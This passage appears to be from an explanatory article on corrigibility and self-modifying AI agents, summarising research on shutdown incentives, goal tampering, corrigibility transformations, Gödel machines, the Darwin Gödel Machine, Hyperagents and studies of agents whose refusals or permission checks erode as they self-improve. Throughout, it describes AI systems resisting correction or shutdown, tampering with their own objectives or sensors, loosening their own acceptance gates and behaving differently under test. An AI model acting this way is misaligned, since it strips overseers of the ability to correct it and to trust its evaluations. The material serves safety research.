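| Realistic | By its present objective, with a correct prediction of what it will do after the change | €1.20 | €2.00 | It keeps *w* at €2 |

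The hedonistic system leaves the house cold and gives itself a perfect score. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program that uses a bug in its text interface to replace its objective with one that always returns the maximum. After that, it only has to keep anyone from changing the objective back, so in the worst case it becomes a "survival agent" that is hard to stop. It might instead become indifferent to being switched off, and they leave open which would happen.

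The ignorant system has no reason either to damage itself or to avoid doing so. It could set *w* to zero by accident because it wrongly predicts that it would still heat the house afterwards.

Only the realistic system behaves as Omohundro expected. Everitt and colleagues proved that if it starts with a best policy for its objective, every later version of it will also act as well as possible by that original objective. Hibbard had already concluded in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that, under some usual assumptions, agents able to change their objectives would not choose to. But he proved only that at least one best policy leaves the objective unchanged, while the later theorem covers every best policy.

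The theorem assumes that the system knows exactly what each change would do to it, and does not cover tampering with the inputs. A realistic chess program might still alter the board software to report wins, and a realistic heating system might warm its own thermometer.

### When the owner wants a different objective

Suppose the owner decides that fuel has become too expensive and wants to lower *w* to €0.50, which would make the system skip the hour of heating. Judged by the present *w* of €2, each skipped hour is a loss of €0.80, and a winter with 1,000 such hours is a loss of €800. A realistic system would accept any cost below €800 to prevent the change, if it had a way, for the same reason that it would not set *w* to zero itself.

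Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that if the designers specified the objective wrongly and tried to correct it, the system would resist. They do not prove this, because their theorem covers only changes that the system makes to itself. But it follows from the same arithmetic whenever the system can influence what its owner does.

Learning can suffer in the same way. A realistic system meant to learn *w* from residents' complaints would judge all future values of *w* by the current one, so it would have a reason to switch the learning off. It might also stop trying new actions, since experiments usually lower its score on its current objective.

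An ignorant system would not resist the owner, because it would wrongly expect to go on heating as before. But its designers would be relying on a mistaken prediction that a more capable system might not make. The machine in the off-switch game avoids this problem by treating the owner's decision as information about the right objective, but it stops deferring once it is confident enough about that objective.

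### Passing the stop response on

A system that accepts a stop command today is of little use if it replaces itself tomorrow with a version that doesn't. The stop response therefore has to satisfy two conditions:

- The system stops when its controllers tell it to.
- It turns itself only into versions, and builds only other agents, that meet both conditions.

The stop response lasts through every rewrite if each version stops on command and builds only agents that meet these same two conditions. Even a small chance of failure adds up over many rewrites. If each rewrite has a 99.9% chance of preserving the stop response, the chance that it survives 1,000 rewrites is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. An acceptance test can check fairly easily whether a new version stops on command, but testing whether that version will build only agents that stop is much harder.

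Utility indifference, which compensates a system for being stopped, does nothing to secure the second condition. In effect, a compensated system chooses its actions by what they achieve if nobody presses the button. Suppose building a helper would add 100 points to the system's score on its job, and giving the helper a stop function would reduce that to 99. Because of the compensation, these scores are the same whether or not anybody presses the button, so the system leaves the stop function out.

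### Scoring a system as if it had refused

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a way to change almost any goal into one that leads the system to accept updates. An update can be a new objective or a shutdown, which Hudson treats as a switch to the goal of shutting down. Updates must come through a channel the developers have defined, and the system may still resist changes made any other way, such as by a hacker's command.

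The transformation has four steps:

1. **Make the system short-sighted.** Developers replace the original goal with a reward for each single action. The reward equals the total that the action is predicted to bring in the long run under the original goal. The system still acts with the future in mind, but only because the predictions include it.
2. **Let it refuse updates for free.** Every action now comes in two versions, one that accepts updates and one that refuses them. Paying to sabotage the update channel becomes a waste.
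3. **Score every action as if the system had refused.** The reward is the predicted total with refusal, even if the system accepts.
4. **Add a small bonus for accepting.** This breaks the tie.

For example, a task is worth 10 points, unplugging the off switch subtracts 1, and the bonus is 0.5. If the system leaves the switch alone and accepts updates, its expected total under the original goal is only 4 because somebody may stop it.

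| Action | Score under the original goal | Score after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task, accept updates | 4 | 10.5 |
| Unplug the switch, refuse updates | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch, accept updates | 9 | 9.5 |

After the transformation, the system's best choice is to do the task and accept updates. Hudson proved that the system does the same work under the new goal as under the original, as long as nobody requests an update. The proof assumes that the original goal doesn't include preserving itself for its own sake, and that the system's surroundings react the same way whichever goal it has.

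Developers can also remove the hedonistic system's incentive to change its own goal or beliefs by giving the reward after the system chooses an action but before the action takes effect. Any change the action makes to the goal or beliefs then comes too late to raise the reward.

Like Thornley's proposal, this one discourages sabotage only if sabotage costs something, so Hudson advises developers to make the update channel costly to disrupt.

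To pass the response on, Hudson first adds a penalty for building any agent that doesn't both accept updates and pass that acceptance on. The penalty has to exceed what the system could gain by building one. If an agent that refuses updates is worth 36 to the original goal and one that accepts them is worth 30, the gain is 6, so a penalty of 7 is enough. Hudson also lets the system refuse updates on behalf of every agent descended from it, and then applies the same four steps. The system now scores an agent that accepts updates as if nobody would ever update it, which removes much of the advantage of building one that refuses them.

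Hudson proved that this version works, but only in a model where developers know exactly which actions create unacceptable agents. Real developers would have to list those actions themselves, and a system facing a large penalty would have a reason to find unlisted actions that achieve the same result.

Hudson tested the basic version in two gridworlds, which are small simulated grids of squares. In one, an agent had to cross two squares to reach its goal. Each square had a 90% chance of shutting it down, one through a proper signal and the other through an improper one. The agent could press a button to disable either square, and most versions could also ignore the proper signal without penalty. The table shows the results of 64 training runs for each method, with the improper square already disabled.

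| Training method | Accepted the proper shutdown | Ignored it | Disabled the square beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility transformation | 92.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Large reward for shutting down | 9.4% | 82.8% | 0% |
| Ordinary training | 7.8% | 85.9% | 0% |
| No ability to ignore the signal | 1.6% | 0% | 79.7% |

The signal came only 90% of the time, which means the transformed agent accepted it almost every time it could. The last row shows a risk of hard-coding obedience, because agents that had to obey the signal learned to prevent it. The second row is a weaker comparison. The reward for shutting down was four times the reward for reaching the goal, so accepting was the best choice and the agents failed to learn it.

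In the other gridworld, an agent collected ripe and unripe fruit. Picking certain unripe fruit usually triggered an update that would make the agent pick only ripe fruit. Where fruit was scarce, the transformed agent accepted the update in 95% of cases, compared with 74% for an agent that received a large reward for being updated and 5% for an agent with ordinary training. Agents that could not refuse the update mostly avoided the fruit that triggered it.

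These are very small worlds, and Hudson did not test the extension to newly built agents or apply the method to language models.

### Five objectives in order

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives the system several objectives and ranks them, with weights far enough apart that the task can never outweigh the safety objectives. The paper again uses the off-switch game, with an AI assistant as the machine. The example weights below satisfy Nayebi's conditions if any irreversible step lowers the score on the fourth objective by at least 0.5.

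| Objective | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Defer to people | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 10 |
| Keep the off switch working | 0 if the chance that it works is unchanged, otherwise down to −1 | 7 |
| Tell the truth | +1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1 | 6 |
| Avoid irreversible effects | 0 if the action leaves other aims as achievable as before, otherwise down to −1 | 5 |
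| Do the task | Between −1 and +1 | 1 |

If the assistant acts without approval, its first score falls from +1 to −1, which lowers the weighted total by 20 points. Truthfulness, caution and the task together could raise it by at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19. Nayebi proved that, for a single decision, an assistant that maximises the weighted total always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth. Unlike in the ordinary off-switch game, this holds even if the human often makes mistakes.

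A real system would have to learn these objectives and would get them slightly wrong. The probability of a violation is then at most a constant times the combined error. For the weights above the constant is 3.2, so a combined error of 0.005 would lead to violations in at most 1.6% of decisions.

The guarantee is much weaker over several rounds. It requires every safety margin to exceed a quantity that grows with γ, the factor by which the system discounts later rewards. Let *m* be the smallest margin. Nayebi's conditions force the first weight to be at least 2*m* and the next three to be at least *m* each, so the weights add up to at least 5*m*. The requirement then becomes

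*m* > 2 × 5*m* × γ/(1 − γ)

which holds only if γ is below 1/11. A system that met it would value a reward in the next round at less than a tenth of the same reward now, whereas Hudson's experiments used a γ of 0.95. The bound on violations also grows more than elevenfold with each extra round. The theorem therefore offers little assurance about long tasks.

Nayebi assumes that the action that creates a new agent copies the five objectives into it, so the new agent also has the stop response. The fourth objective also penalises the system for changing its own objectives or weights, or for getting people to change them. This helps preserve the stop response, but it brings back some of the realistic system's tendency to preserve its present goals. People who wanted different objectives might do better to shut the system down and install another.

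If someone tampers with the objectives, no method can decide for every possible agent whether it will ever break the rules. Nayebi proved this by showing that such a method would also solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing had proved that no program can answer that question in all cases. However, people can check an agent over a fixed number of steps in a reasonable time, so it would make sense for its permission to run to expire after those steps.

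### Two parts that can veto each other

In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, John Wentworth and David Lorell divide the system into two parts, one devoted to its job and one to shutting down properly. The first plans as if nobody will press the shutdown button, whatever happens, and the second plans as if somebody certainly will. Unless both agree on an action, the system takes a default action such as doing nothing.

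Each part agrees to let the other take over if its own assumption is wrong, because it treats being wrong as impossible. Each also plans as if nothing could affect the button, so neither has a reason to interfere with it.

The veto also covers agents that the system builds. In an example from the discussion of the proposal, a system should make petrol cars until someone presses the button and electric cars afterwards. It can build a factory that makes petrol cars forever or one that switches when the button is pressed. The system's first part is indifferent between them because it expects no press, but its second part expects one and so vetoes the factory that can't switch.

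The main objection is that both parts act on false beliefs. If an operator is reaching for the button, a trader could offer the system a bet that pays €1 if nobody presses it and costs €100 if somebody does. The first part would accept because it believes nobody will press the button, and the second would have no reason to object if its definition of a proper shutdown ignored money. Wentworth and Lorell expect some inefficiency in any system that accepts shutdown, but a system that acts on false beliefs about its controllers could make worse mistakes than losing a bet.

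They also concede that nothing in the design makes the system keep the button working or the operators safe. If the system harmed the operators as a side effect of its work, neither part would necessarily count that as a loss. And if the second part rated doing nothing as the best possible outcome, it would veto every other action.

### Changes that need a proof

Another approach is to let a system change anything about itself, but only after it has proved that the change is an improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical design for such a system. Its initial software contains an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher, which looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now would achieve more of the objective than keeping the current software. The machine switches to the new program once the searcher has found both.

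"Leaving the software as it is" includes continuing the search, so the machine doesn't take the first small improvement if a much better one is likely soon. The new program may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

People fix the objective and the axioms, which are the statements the machine may use in a proof without proving them. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, the resources each operation uses and whatever people know about the surroundings. Nobody has to approve each change, so people control the machine almost entirely by getting these statements right beforehand. If one of the axioms is the false statement that a radiator never fails, the machine can validly prove that it should remove the software that detects a failure.

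A proof also protects only what the objective includes. Schmidhuber's standard objective adds up the rewards over the machine's remaining lifetime and allows for actions that extend it. Unless the designers put the stop response into the objective or into hardware that the software can't alter, the machine might prove that it would earn more reward without that response.

A system can seldom prove that a rewrite would improve it. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so a machine that required such proofs would have to ignore some real improvements even if it had unlimited time. A real machine would also miss improvements whose proofs are too long for it to find.

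Another, more ordinary obstacle is the need for suitable axioms. Suppose the heating system tries to prove that it should move its warm-up estimate halfway towards each measurement instead of a tenth of the way. Last winter's records may make this likely, but a proof needs axioms about the weather, the house and the residents. Schmidhuber allows axioms about probabilities, so the system could prove that a change is better on average, but somebody would have to supply those axioms first.

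Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much either if no proof exists. Engineers, however, constantly accept changes without proof because the changes did well in tests. This makes self-modification practical, but test results are limited evidence, and a system can adapt too closely to the tests.

### Losing the ability to learn from correction

A self-change can improve a system's measured performance and still leave it less able to learn. This is the *utility–learning tension*, which Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, analyse mathematically. They divide a learner into five parts that it might edit:

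| Part | What it covers | A change in the heating system |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Update rules and training schedules | Move the warm-up estimate by a half instead of a tenth |
| Representational | The patterns the system can express | Relate warm-up time to outdoor temperature by a curve instead of a straight line |
| Architectural | How information flows between components | Send the weather forecast to the component that estimates warm-up time |
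| Substrate | The computer and memory it runs on | Move from the thermostat's chip to a larger computer |
| Metacognitive | Which changes the system tries and approves | Consider only changes that promise to save fuel |

The deciding factor in their analysis is how many different patterns the system could come to express by changing itself. They measure this by the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the largest number of cases that a family of predictors can sort into two groups in every possible way.

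Suppose the heating system predicts from the outdoor temperature whether residents will complain. It uses a polynomial, a formula built from powers of the temperature, and may add another power whenever this improves the fit. With records from ten days at different temperatures, a polynomial up to the ninth power can match any pattern of complaints exactly, even one generated by coin tosses. A perfect fit to those ten days is therefore no evidence that the formula can predict complaints on the eleventh.

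Wang and colleagues proved that a system is guaranteed to learn, given enough data from any source, if and only if the VC dimension of everything it could reach by rewriting itself has a fixed upper limit. Changes to the system's representation or architecture can break this limit, even if each change looked like an improvement when the system made it, but switching to another update rule within the same family doesn't.

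The proposed remedy is to accept a change only if it meets two conditions. It must reduce the error on separate validation data by a set margin, and the new version must stay within a family of limited capacity that people chose before seeing those data. Suppose the validation error is within 2 percentage points of the true error for every member of the family, and people want each change to reduce the true error by at least 1 point. The validation error must then fall by at least 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 points. If the true error starts at 20% and the best member of the family has a true error of 5%, the system can make at most 15 such changes.

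This works only while the gates stay in place. A system that could edit them would have a reason to loosen them whenever they blocked a change that would raise its score. A further test could protect the gates, but then something would have to protect that test. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or requiring every change to them to preserve the same capacity limit, but they don't claim to solve this regress.

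The theorem is about learning in general. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), by the same researchers, applies the idea to correction by people. It defines a system as *teachable* if it can still take in new human information after any changes it is allowed to make to itself. Its list of editable parts has memory and reward in place of architecture and substrate.

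A system that rewrites itself may lose teachability in several ways. If it has too much capacity, it may treat a correction as an isolated exception and change nothing else. If it has become too narrow, it may have discarded a concept it needs to understand the correction, and limiting its capacity does not prevent this. It may also reduce the weight its update rule gives to corrections.

A heating system that rewrites itself could easily reduce how much it learns from complaints. Suppose it sets its target temperature from complaints, and the residents now want the house 3 °C warmer. If each complaint moves the target a tenth of the way to the temperature they want, 20 complaints raise it by about 2.6 °C. If the system has cut that tenth to a thousandth because complaints kept raising its fuel costs, the same 20 complaints raise it by only 0.06 °C. The system still accepts every complaint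 and obeys the off switch, so testing its stop response would not reveal the change.

There is little experimental evidence for this so far. Wang and colleagues trained two models, the second for longer than the first, and then gave both the same corrections. Accuracy on the original task was almost identical, at 91.7% and 91.5%. The corrections improved accuracy by 0.50 percentage points in the first model and 0.44 in the second, but the results varied by more than 0.3 points either way, far more than the 0.06-point difference between the models. Neither model had modified itself. Research on "loss of plasticity" provides better support. It has found that neural networks can become worse at learning new things after long training, but it doesn't establish that a system would cause this loss to protect its score.

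One of their proposals is easy to add to an acceptance test. Before a new version goes into service, people give a copy a fixed set of corrections and measure how much its behaviour changes, including in cases the corrections didn't mention. For the heating system, the rule might be that 20 simulated complaints must raise the target temperature by at least 2 °C. The manufacturer could run this test without understanding the new code, but the result would be misleading if the system recognised the test and responded to complaints only then.

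## Experiments with AI agents that change their own code

Researchers who build self-modifying agents test each change, because they can almost never supply the proofs that a Gödel machine requires. Their agents consist of a language model and a scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and other code around the model. In the two best-known experiments, the researchers froze the model's weights and let the agent rewrite its scaffold.

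### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one simple programming agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Their system then repeated four steps:

1. **Choose a parent.** An archive holds every working version so far. The system picks one at random, favouring versions with high scores and few offspring, but every version keeps some chance.
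2. **Let the parent edit its own code.** The system analyses logs of the parent's test results and proposes one new feature. The parent writes that feature into its code, which produces a child.
3. **Test the child.** It first attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to a larger set, and the strongest versions attempt up to 200.
4. **Store the child.** It enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

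After 80 rounds, the agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from public software projects, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These scores are modest by today's standards, but the underlying model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench run) did not change. The agent's new code let it view specific lines of a file instead of the whole file, make several attempts at a task, and have a model pick the best one. The new code also improved results with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the run. With that model, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

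Keeping an archive of earlier versions helped the system improve. Two ancestors of the best agent had scored below their parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest working version, a single bad edit made later progress harder. The archive also gives people a record of every change and earlier versions to roll back to.

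The fourth step, however, is a weak acceptance test. A child agent that had stopped refusing harmful requests would enter the archive on the same terms as any other. Zhang and colleagues monitored the code changes and found no harmful behaviour, but they acknowledge that the loop could amplify bad behaviour over many generations if the benchmark doesn't measure it. As one remedy, they suggest exploring a component that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system, and that the agent cannot modify.

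### Hyperagents, which also edit the way they improve

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns test results into a proposal for the next change, and the agent couldn't alter it. The agent could still get better at improving itself, because editing its own code is a programming task like those in the benchmark. The same would not be true of an agent whose job was to write poetry, because getting better at poetry would not make it better at editing its code.

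Some of the same researchers removed this restriction in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They combined a *task agent*, which does the job, and a *meta agent*, which rewrites both agents, in one editable program. The meta agent's first instruction was simply to modify any part of the code.

They ran this system on programming, on predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, and on designing rewards for training a simulated robot. In programming, it did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine. On the paper task, its accuracy on unseen papers reached 71%, while the unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine scored zero in the median run. The initial agent also scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, which makes part of that gap less impressive. A hand-adapted version of the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 59%, but the difference from 71% was not statistically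 significant.

A test on a task new to the system, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, gives better evidence that the improvement procedure itself had improved. The researchers took meta agents from the earlier runs, froze them, and gave them 50 rounds to produce a good grader. The table shows the median gain in accuracy over five runs.

| What the researchers carried over from the earlier runs | Gain after 50 rounds |
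|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| Only the task agent | 10 points |
| Only the meta agent | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. During the earlier runs, meta agents had written themselves features that nobody had asked for: a database of past scores, a store of notes on what had worked, rules for making bolder changes when many rounds remained, and, in one case, a check for lopsided answers. This check showed that one version was accepting 99% of papers and was right only 49% of the time. After a correction, its accuracy rose to 63%.

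The agent could rewrite its notes, but the researchers kept their own logs of every prompt, code change and result.

### What people still fixed

Both systems belong to the fifth degree of self-optimisation because they rewrite their own code, but there was much that people did not let them change.

| | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the language model | Fixed | Fixed |
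| Tasks and scoring | Fixed | Fixed |
| Procedure for proposing the next change | Fixed, though the agent that carries it out can change | Editable |
| Choice of parents | Fixed | Fixed, except in one side experiment |
| Number of rounds | Fixed | Fixed, and the agent knows how many remain |
| Isolation | Closed test environment with strict time limits | Closed containers without general internet access, with limits on time, memory and computing power |

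The choice of parents shows how much a fixed rule can influence without anyone approving a single change. In *Hyperagents*, the chance that a version becomes a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(*s* − *m*))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

where *s* is its score, *m* is the average of the three highest scores in the archive, and *n* is the number of working children it already has. Suppose the archive holds three versions with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and they have four, one and no children. Their chances are then 22%, 38% and 40%. The weakest version is the most likely parent because nobody has built on it yet. A designer who dropped the second factor would send the search in quite another direction, with the same model and the same test.

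In the side experiment, the researchers started with random selection and let the hyperagents rewrite the selection rule. The average test score was 0.43 with random selection, 0.49 with the rule the agents wrote, and 0.53 with the rule people had written. With five runs each, none of these differences was statistically significant. The experiment showed no sign that keeping this rule under human control reduced performance.

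Zhang and colleagues point out that every real system has some parts it cannot change, such as its hardware or its objective, and describe their work as reducing how much is fixed. They would like future versions to modify the evaluation as well. They also warn that such systems could change faster than people can audit them, and that the agents may become harder to isolate as they grow more capable.

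### Changes in behaviour that the test doesn't measure

Both experiments scored agents on how well they did their tasks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured safety separately from performance as agents improved themselves by changing their memory, tools, workflow or model weights.

In the memory experiment, a programming agent worked through a set of ordinary software problems three times and stored lessons from its attempts. In the workflow experiment, an optimiser spent 20 rounds rearranging the steps an agent followed to solve programming tasks. The researchers then asked both agents to write harmful code.

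| What had changed | Requests refused before | Requests refused after | Refused after a simple remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The fix for the memory was an instruction to treat stored lessons as references and decide independently. The fix for the workflow was a safety reminder at the step where the agent combined its answers. Both helped a little, but neither brought refusals back to the original level.

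The new workflow made three attempts at each task and picked the best, which is sensible for ordinary programming. When the request was harmful, however, the selection step tended to favour the most detailed answer, so it could choose a working attack over a harmless imitation of one. A person who reviewed the change by reading it would probably have thought it harmless and approved it.

Some changes were gradual and others sudden. When models trained on tasks they had generated themselves, their safety scores declined over 200 training steps. A simulated customer service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and came to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60 its behaviour had collapsed. Monthly inspections might catch a gradual decline early, but after a sudden one the agent could hand out refunds for weeks before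 the next inspection.

The results for tools need more caution. Agents first did a harmless job that led them to create a tool, then a similar job with a security trap in it. Across eight language models, they handled the second job unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. This doesn't show that reusing tools made them less safe, because there was no comparison to agents without stored tools. Agents were also poor at spotting malicious code in software from the internet. The best model refused only 7.3% of the infected projects, rising to 69% when the researchers told it to check for safety.

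Shao and colleagues used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Their most useful finding for control, which doesn't depend on the exact rates, is that an agent can pass a test of its work, and even improve its score, while losing a safeguard that the test doesn't check.

### Frozen weights in a changing system

The memory and workflow experiments did not change the model's weights, so an inspector who checked only for retraining would have concluded that nothing had changed.

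In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) make a related argument that such an agent can improve only so far, because a better scaffold lets the same model do more but does not make the model itself more capable. They compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop.

Their argument begins with a hypothetical agent that solves 20% of its tasks and cannot exceed 40% with its present scaffold. Its future gains with that scaffold can total at most 20 percentage points. If it gained 5 points a round, it would reach the ceiling in four rounds, so over a long run its gains must shrink towards zero. If it then writes itself a tool for testing its code in isolation, and this raises the ceiling to 60%, it can start improving again with the same model. The model's weights may still impose a final ceiling, perhaps at 80%, but an inspector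 who saw the agent level off at 40% would have been wrong to think it had finished improving.

This assumes that a new scaffold can extend what an agent can reach, and that a frozen model has a final ceiling. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues state both assumptions and propose an experiment to test the idea, but they did not run it. Researchers would keep the model fixed, add one ability at a time to the scaffold, and measure both the gain per round and the number of tasks the agent can solve at least once in many tries.

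The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score while its underlying language model stayed frozen, which suggests that an agent can extend its abilities by changing its own code. But the evolved agent may only have solved more reliably the problems that the original could already solve with luck. That would be a real improvement, but to show that the agent's abilities had grown, a second measurement would have to test whether it can solve problems that the original could not solve even with many attempts.

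In 401 software development sessions with AI agents, the amount of changed code fell steadily from one saved change to the next, as one would expect if the agents were running out of improvements to make. But the same pattern appears in more than 9,000 sessions from before programmers used AI, so it may have nothing to do with the limits of a model.

The practical advice is sound even if the hypothesis about ceilings is wrong, because Shao and colleagues found large changes in behaviour without any retraining. According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, current safety frameworks test models with good scaffolds but schedule new assessments around training. An agent that rewrites its scaffold every night can therefore change many times between assessments. Inspectors could instead require a new test whenever the scaffold changes. For an agent that changes this often, the test would have to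 be automatic, and something would have to act on the result.

### When a better version exists but doesn't run

A different group examined that last step in October 2026. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, asked what happens after a test has exposed an unsafe version. They built four kinds of task in which a program must respect someone's permission:

- **Session authorization:** return data only while the user's access is valid.
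- **Filesystem containment:** write files only inside a permitted folder, even if a link in that folder starts to point elsewhere.
- **Tool approval:** use a tool only within the limits of its approval, which cover the amount, the number of uses and the expiry date.
- **User consent:** act only while a simulated user's agreement still applies.

Permissions changed in the middle of each test, so a program couldn't just reuse the first answer. The researchers recorded each action separately from what the program reported. They counted a program as fully correct only if it also completed all the permitted work, so it couldn't succeed by refusing everything.

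Each history began with a correct program. In every round, a language model proposed two new versions, usually to make the program use fewer resources without breaking any rule. This created an incentive to skip checks. In one group of tasks, a full permission check used 12 units, reading a version number used 1 and the action itself used 1. Handling twenty requests with a full check each time used 20 × 13 = 260 units. A program that does one full check and then reads only the version number for the other 19 requests uses 13 + 19 × 2 = 51 units, about 80% less.

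This shortcut is safe as long as the version number changes whenever the permission does. The researchers then introduced delegated permission. Suppose a manager gives an employee access to a file, and the employee passes that access on to an agent. If the manager withdraws the employee's access, the agent's permission ends too, but the version number on the agent's own permission stays the same. The program with the shortcut therefore carries on, while the original program stops because it does a full check every time.

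A version could pass every test and later become unsafe even though its code had not changed. In 22 of 24 histories in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the changes, the program running when the new rule arrived was unsafe. The original program remained correct in all of them.

#### Old scores

The researchers next asked whether such a system would switch to a safe version if it had one. They used parts of two existing frameworks, including the Darwin Gödel Machine's code for choosing parents, updating the archive and calculating scores. They introduced the new rule after 8 rounds in 48 histories.

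When the system ranked versions by their past scores, it was still running an unsafe program after 100 rounds in 22 of the 48 histories, even though the archive contained a correct program in all 22. In one case, the system kept choosing a version from round 3 because it had scored highly under the old rules. That version would have scored zero under the new rules, and the archive contained correct versions from rounds 9 and 13.

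The remedy was to test the stored versions again and replace their scores. In the case just described, the system then switched to the version from round 13 before anyone had written new code. The table compares the two methods after 60 rounds.

| Ranking | Unsafe on the original tests | Unsafe on independent tests | Fully correct on independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores | 22 of 48 | 25 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
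| Refreshed scores | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 | 43 of 48 |

The independent tests combined events in ways the system had not seen. One of the three remaining failures came from a program that stored a separate decision for each request but used a single version number for all of them. Checking the first request updated the number, which made an outdated decision about the second look current. Refreshing the scores could not reveal this error because no original test combined the two requests in that order.

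Which versions the system retested also mattered. An unsafe program can be a useful starting point for a repair, as long as nobody runs it. In a related experiment with 72 histories, retesting only the version chosen as the next parent left 22 unsafe programs running at the end. Retesting the version about to run left no programs running that were unsafe on the original tests, even when the parent was unsafe.

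#### When nothing passes

Sometimes there was no good version among the candidates. Let *A* be the set of programs that pass the current tests, out of the running version and its two proposed successors. A common rule is:

- If *A* contains at least one program, run the one that ranks highest.
- If *A* is empty, keep the running version.

The second line is less cautious than it looks, because rejecting every untested or faulty change leaves in place a version that has just failed the same tests. Under this rule, that version counts as the safe choice only because it is already running.

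Zhang and colleagues compared this rule with three alternatives:

| Rule when *A* is empty | What happens next | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The failed version goes on running | The harm continues |
| Return to the original | The first program runs | It may also be wrong if the rules have changed |
| Validated rollback | An earlier version runs, but only if it passes today's tests | It needs stored versions and time to test them |
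| Pause | Nothing runs until a version passes | Permitted work stops too |

The experiment compared two rules, keeping the current version of a program and returning to the original, using the same failed programs, proposals and test results for both. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each tried to repair 42 failed programs. At the first attempt, both of GPT's proposals failed in 6 cases and both of Sonnet's in 8. Returning to the original restored safety in all 14 of these cases, while keeping the current version restored it in none.

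The failure can last a long time. In another set of 198 histories, the researchers counted 346 rounds in which an unsafe program ran even though the full tests were in use. In every one, the tests had caught the problem, but both new proposals had also failed, and the rule had kept the same code running. All but one of these rounds involved a weaker model, Qwen3 Coder, so a better editing model makes the situation rarer, but using one doesn't determine what should run during a repair.

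Returning to an earlier version also requires care, as it did at Knight Capital. In the 72 histories with a new permission rule, the last version that passed all the old tests was correct in only 37, unsafe in 20, and failed in some other way in 15. Validated rollback avoids this problem by testing the old version under current conditions.

If the new rule makes even the original program wrong, only a pause is safe. The researchers tested this in 24 histories by requiring a receipt that no existing program asked for. The editing model repaired the program after one round in 23 histories and after two in the other, so the pauses were short, though even a short pause might be unsafe in a hospital.

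#### What safety cost

Strict selection did not remove the benefit of self-improvement. The main study followed 288 histories for each method over 12 rounds. The first row shows a method that used only part of the tests for the first three rounds and kept the current version when nothing passed.

| Method | Unsafe at the end | Fully correct at the end | Reduction in running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
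| Partial tests at first, then full tests | 65 | 193 | 60.9% |
| Full tests from the start | 0 | 288 | 43.4% |
| Validated rollback | 0 | 288 | 43.5% |

Many of the less careful method's programs cost less because they skipped necessary checks or left permitted work undone, which makes its savings look larger than the careful method's. The figures also leave out the cost of testing. If each new version handled only one batch of work, testing cost more than the improvement saved. With 100 batches, the total cost was 35 to 37% below the original program's. Careful testing therefore suits a system that uses each version for a while better than one that replaces itself every few minutes.

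The starting point for repairs also mattered, at least with weaker models. In 42 histories that began with an unsafe program, the researchers let the models edit either that program or the original. After six rounds, 14 histories were still unsafe when the models edited the unsafe program, compared with 1 when they edited the original. With GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Sonnet 4.5, at most one remained unsafe from either starting point.

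The experiments took place under favourable conditions. The original programs were correct, the researchers knew the exact rules, the tests applied those rules without error, and the models that proposed changes did not themselves change. In a further trial with airline and retail conversations, the researchers found no clear sign that authorization failures became more common as agents evolved. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how often self-improving agents become unsafe in ordinary use, but much more about what a given selection rule does once an agent has become unsafe.

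People decided whether old scores still counted and what should happen when every candidate failed, and those two decisions determined which program ran in each of these histories. No one picked a version directly. The selection rule is easy to overlook, but an owner who wrote excellent tests and left the rule at its default could have had an unsafe program running for 90 rounds while a correct one was in storage.

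### Separating proposals from acceptance

If the selection rule has this much influence, the agent should not be able to change it to suit its own proposals. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* argues that an agent that both proposes and accepts changes can end up in a loop of confirming its own judgement. An agent that keeps improving against a test also has an incentive to find the test's weaknesses. The survey therefore recommends treating the part that evaluates changes as infrastructure with its own rules, outside the agent's control.

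The evaluating part can still change, but the survey suggests allowing only changes that make it stricter, such as adding tests while keeping the old ones, and keeping a record that people can audit. An agent could then propose a test for delegated permission but could not delete the test for expired permission.

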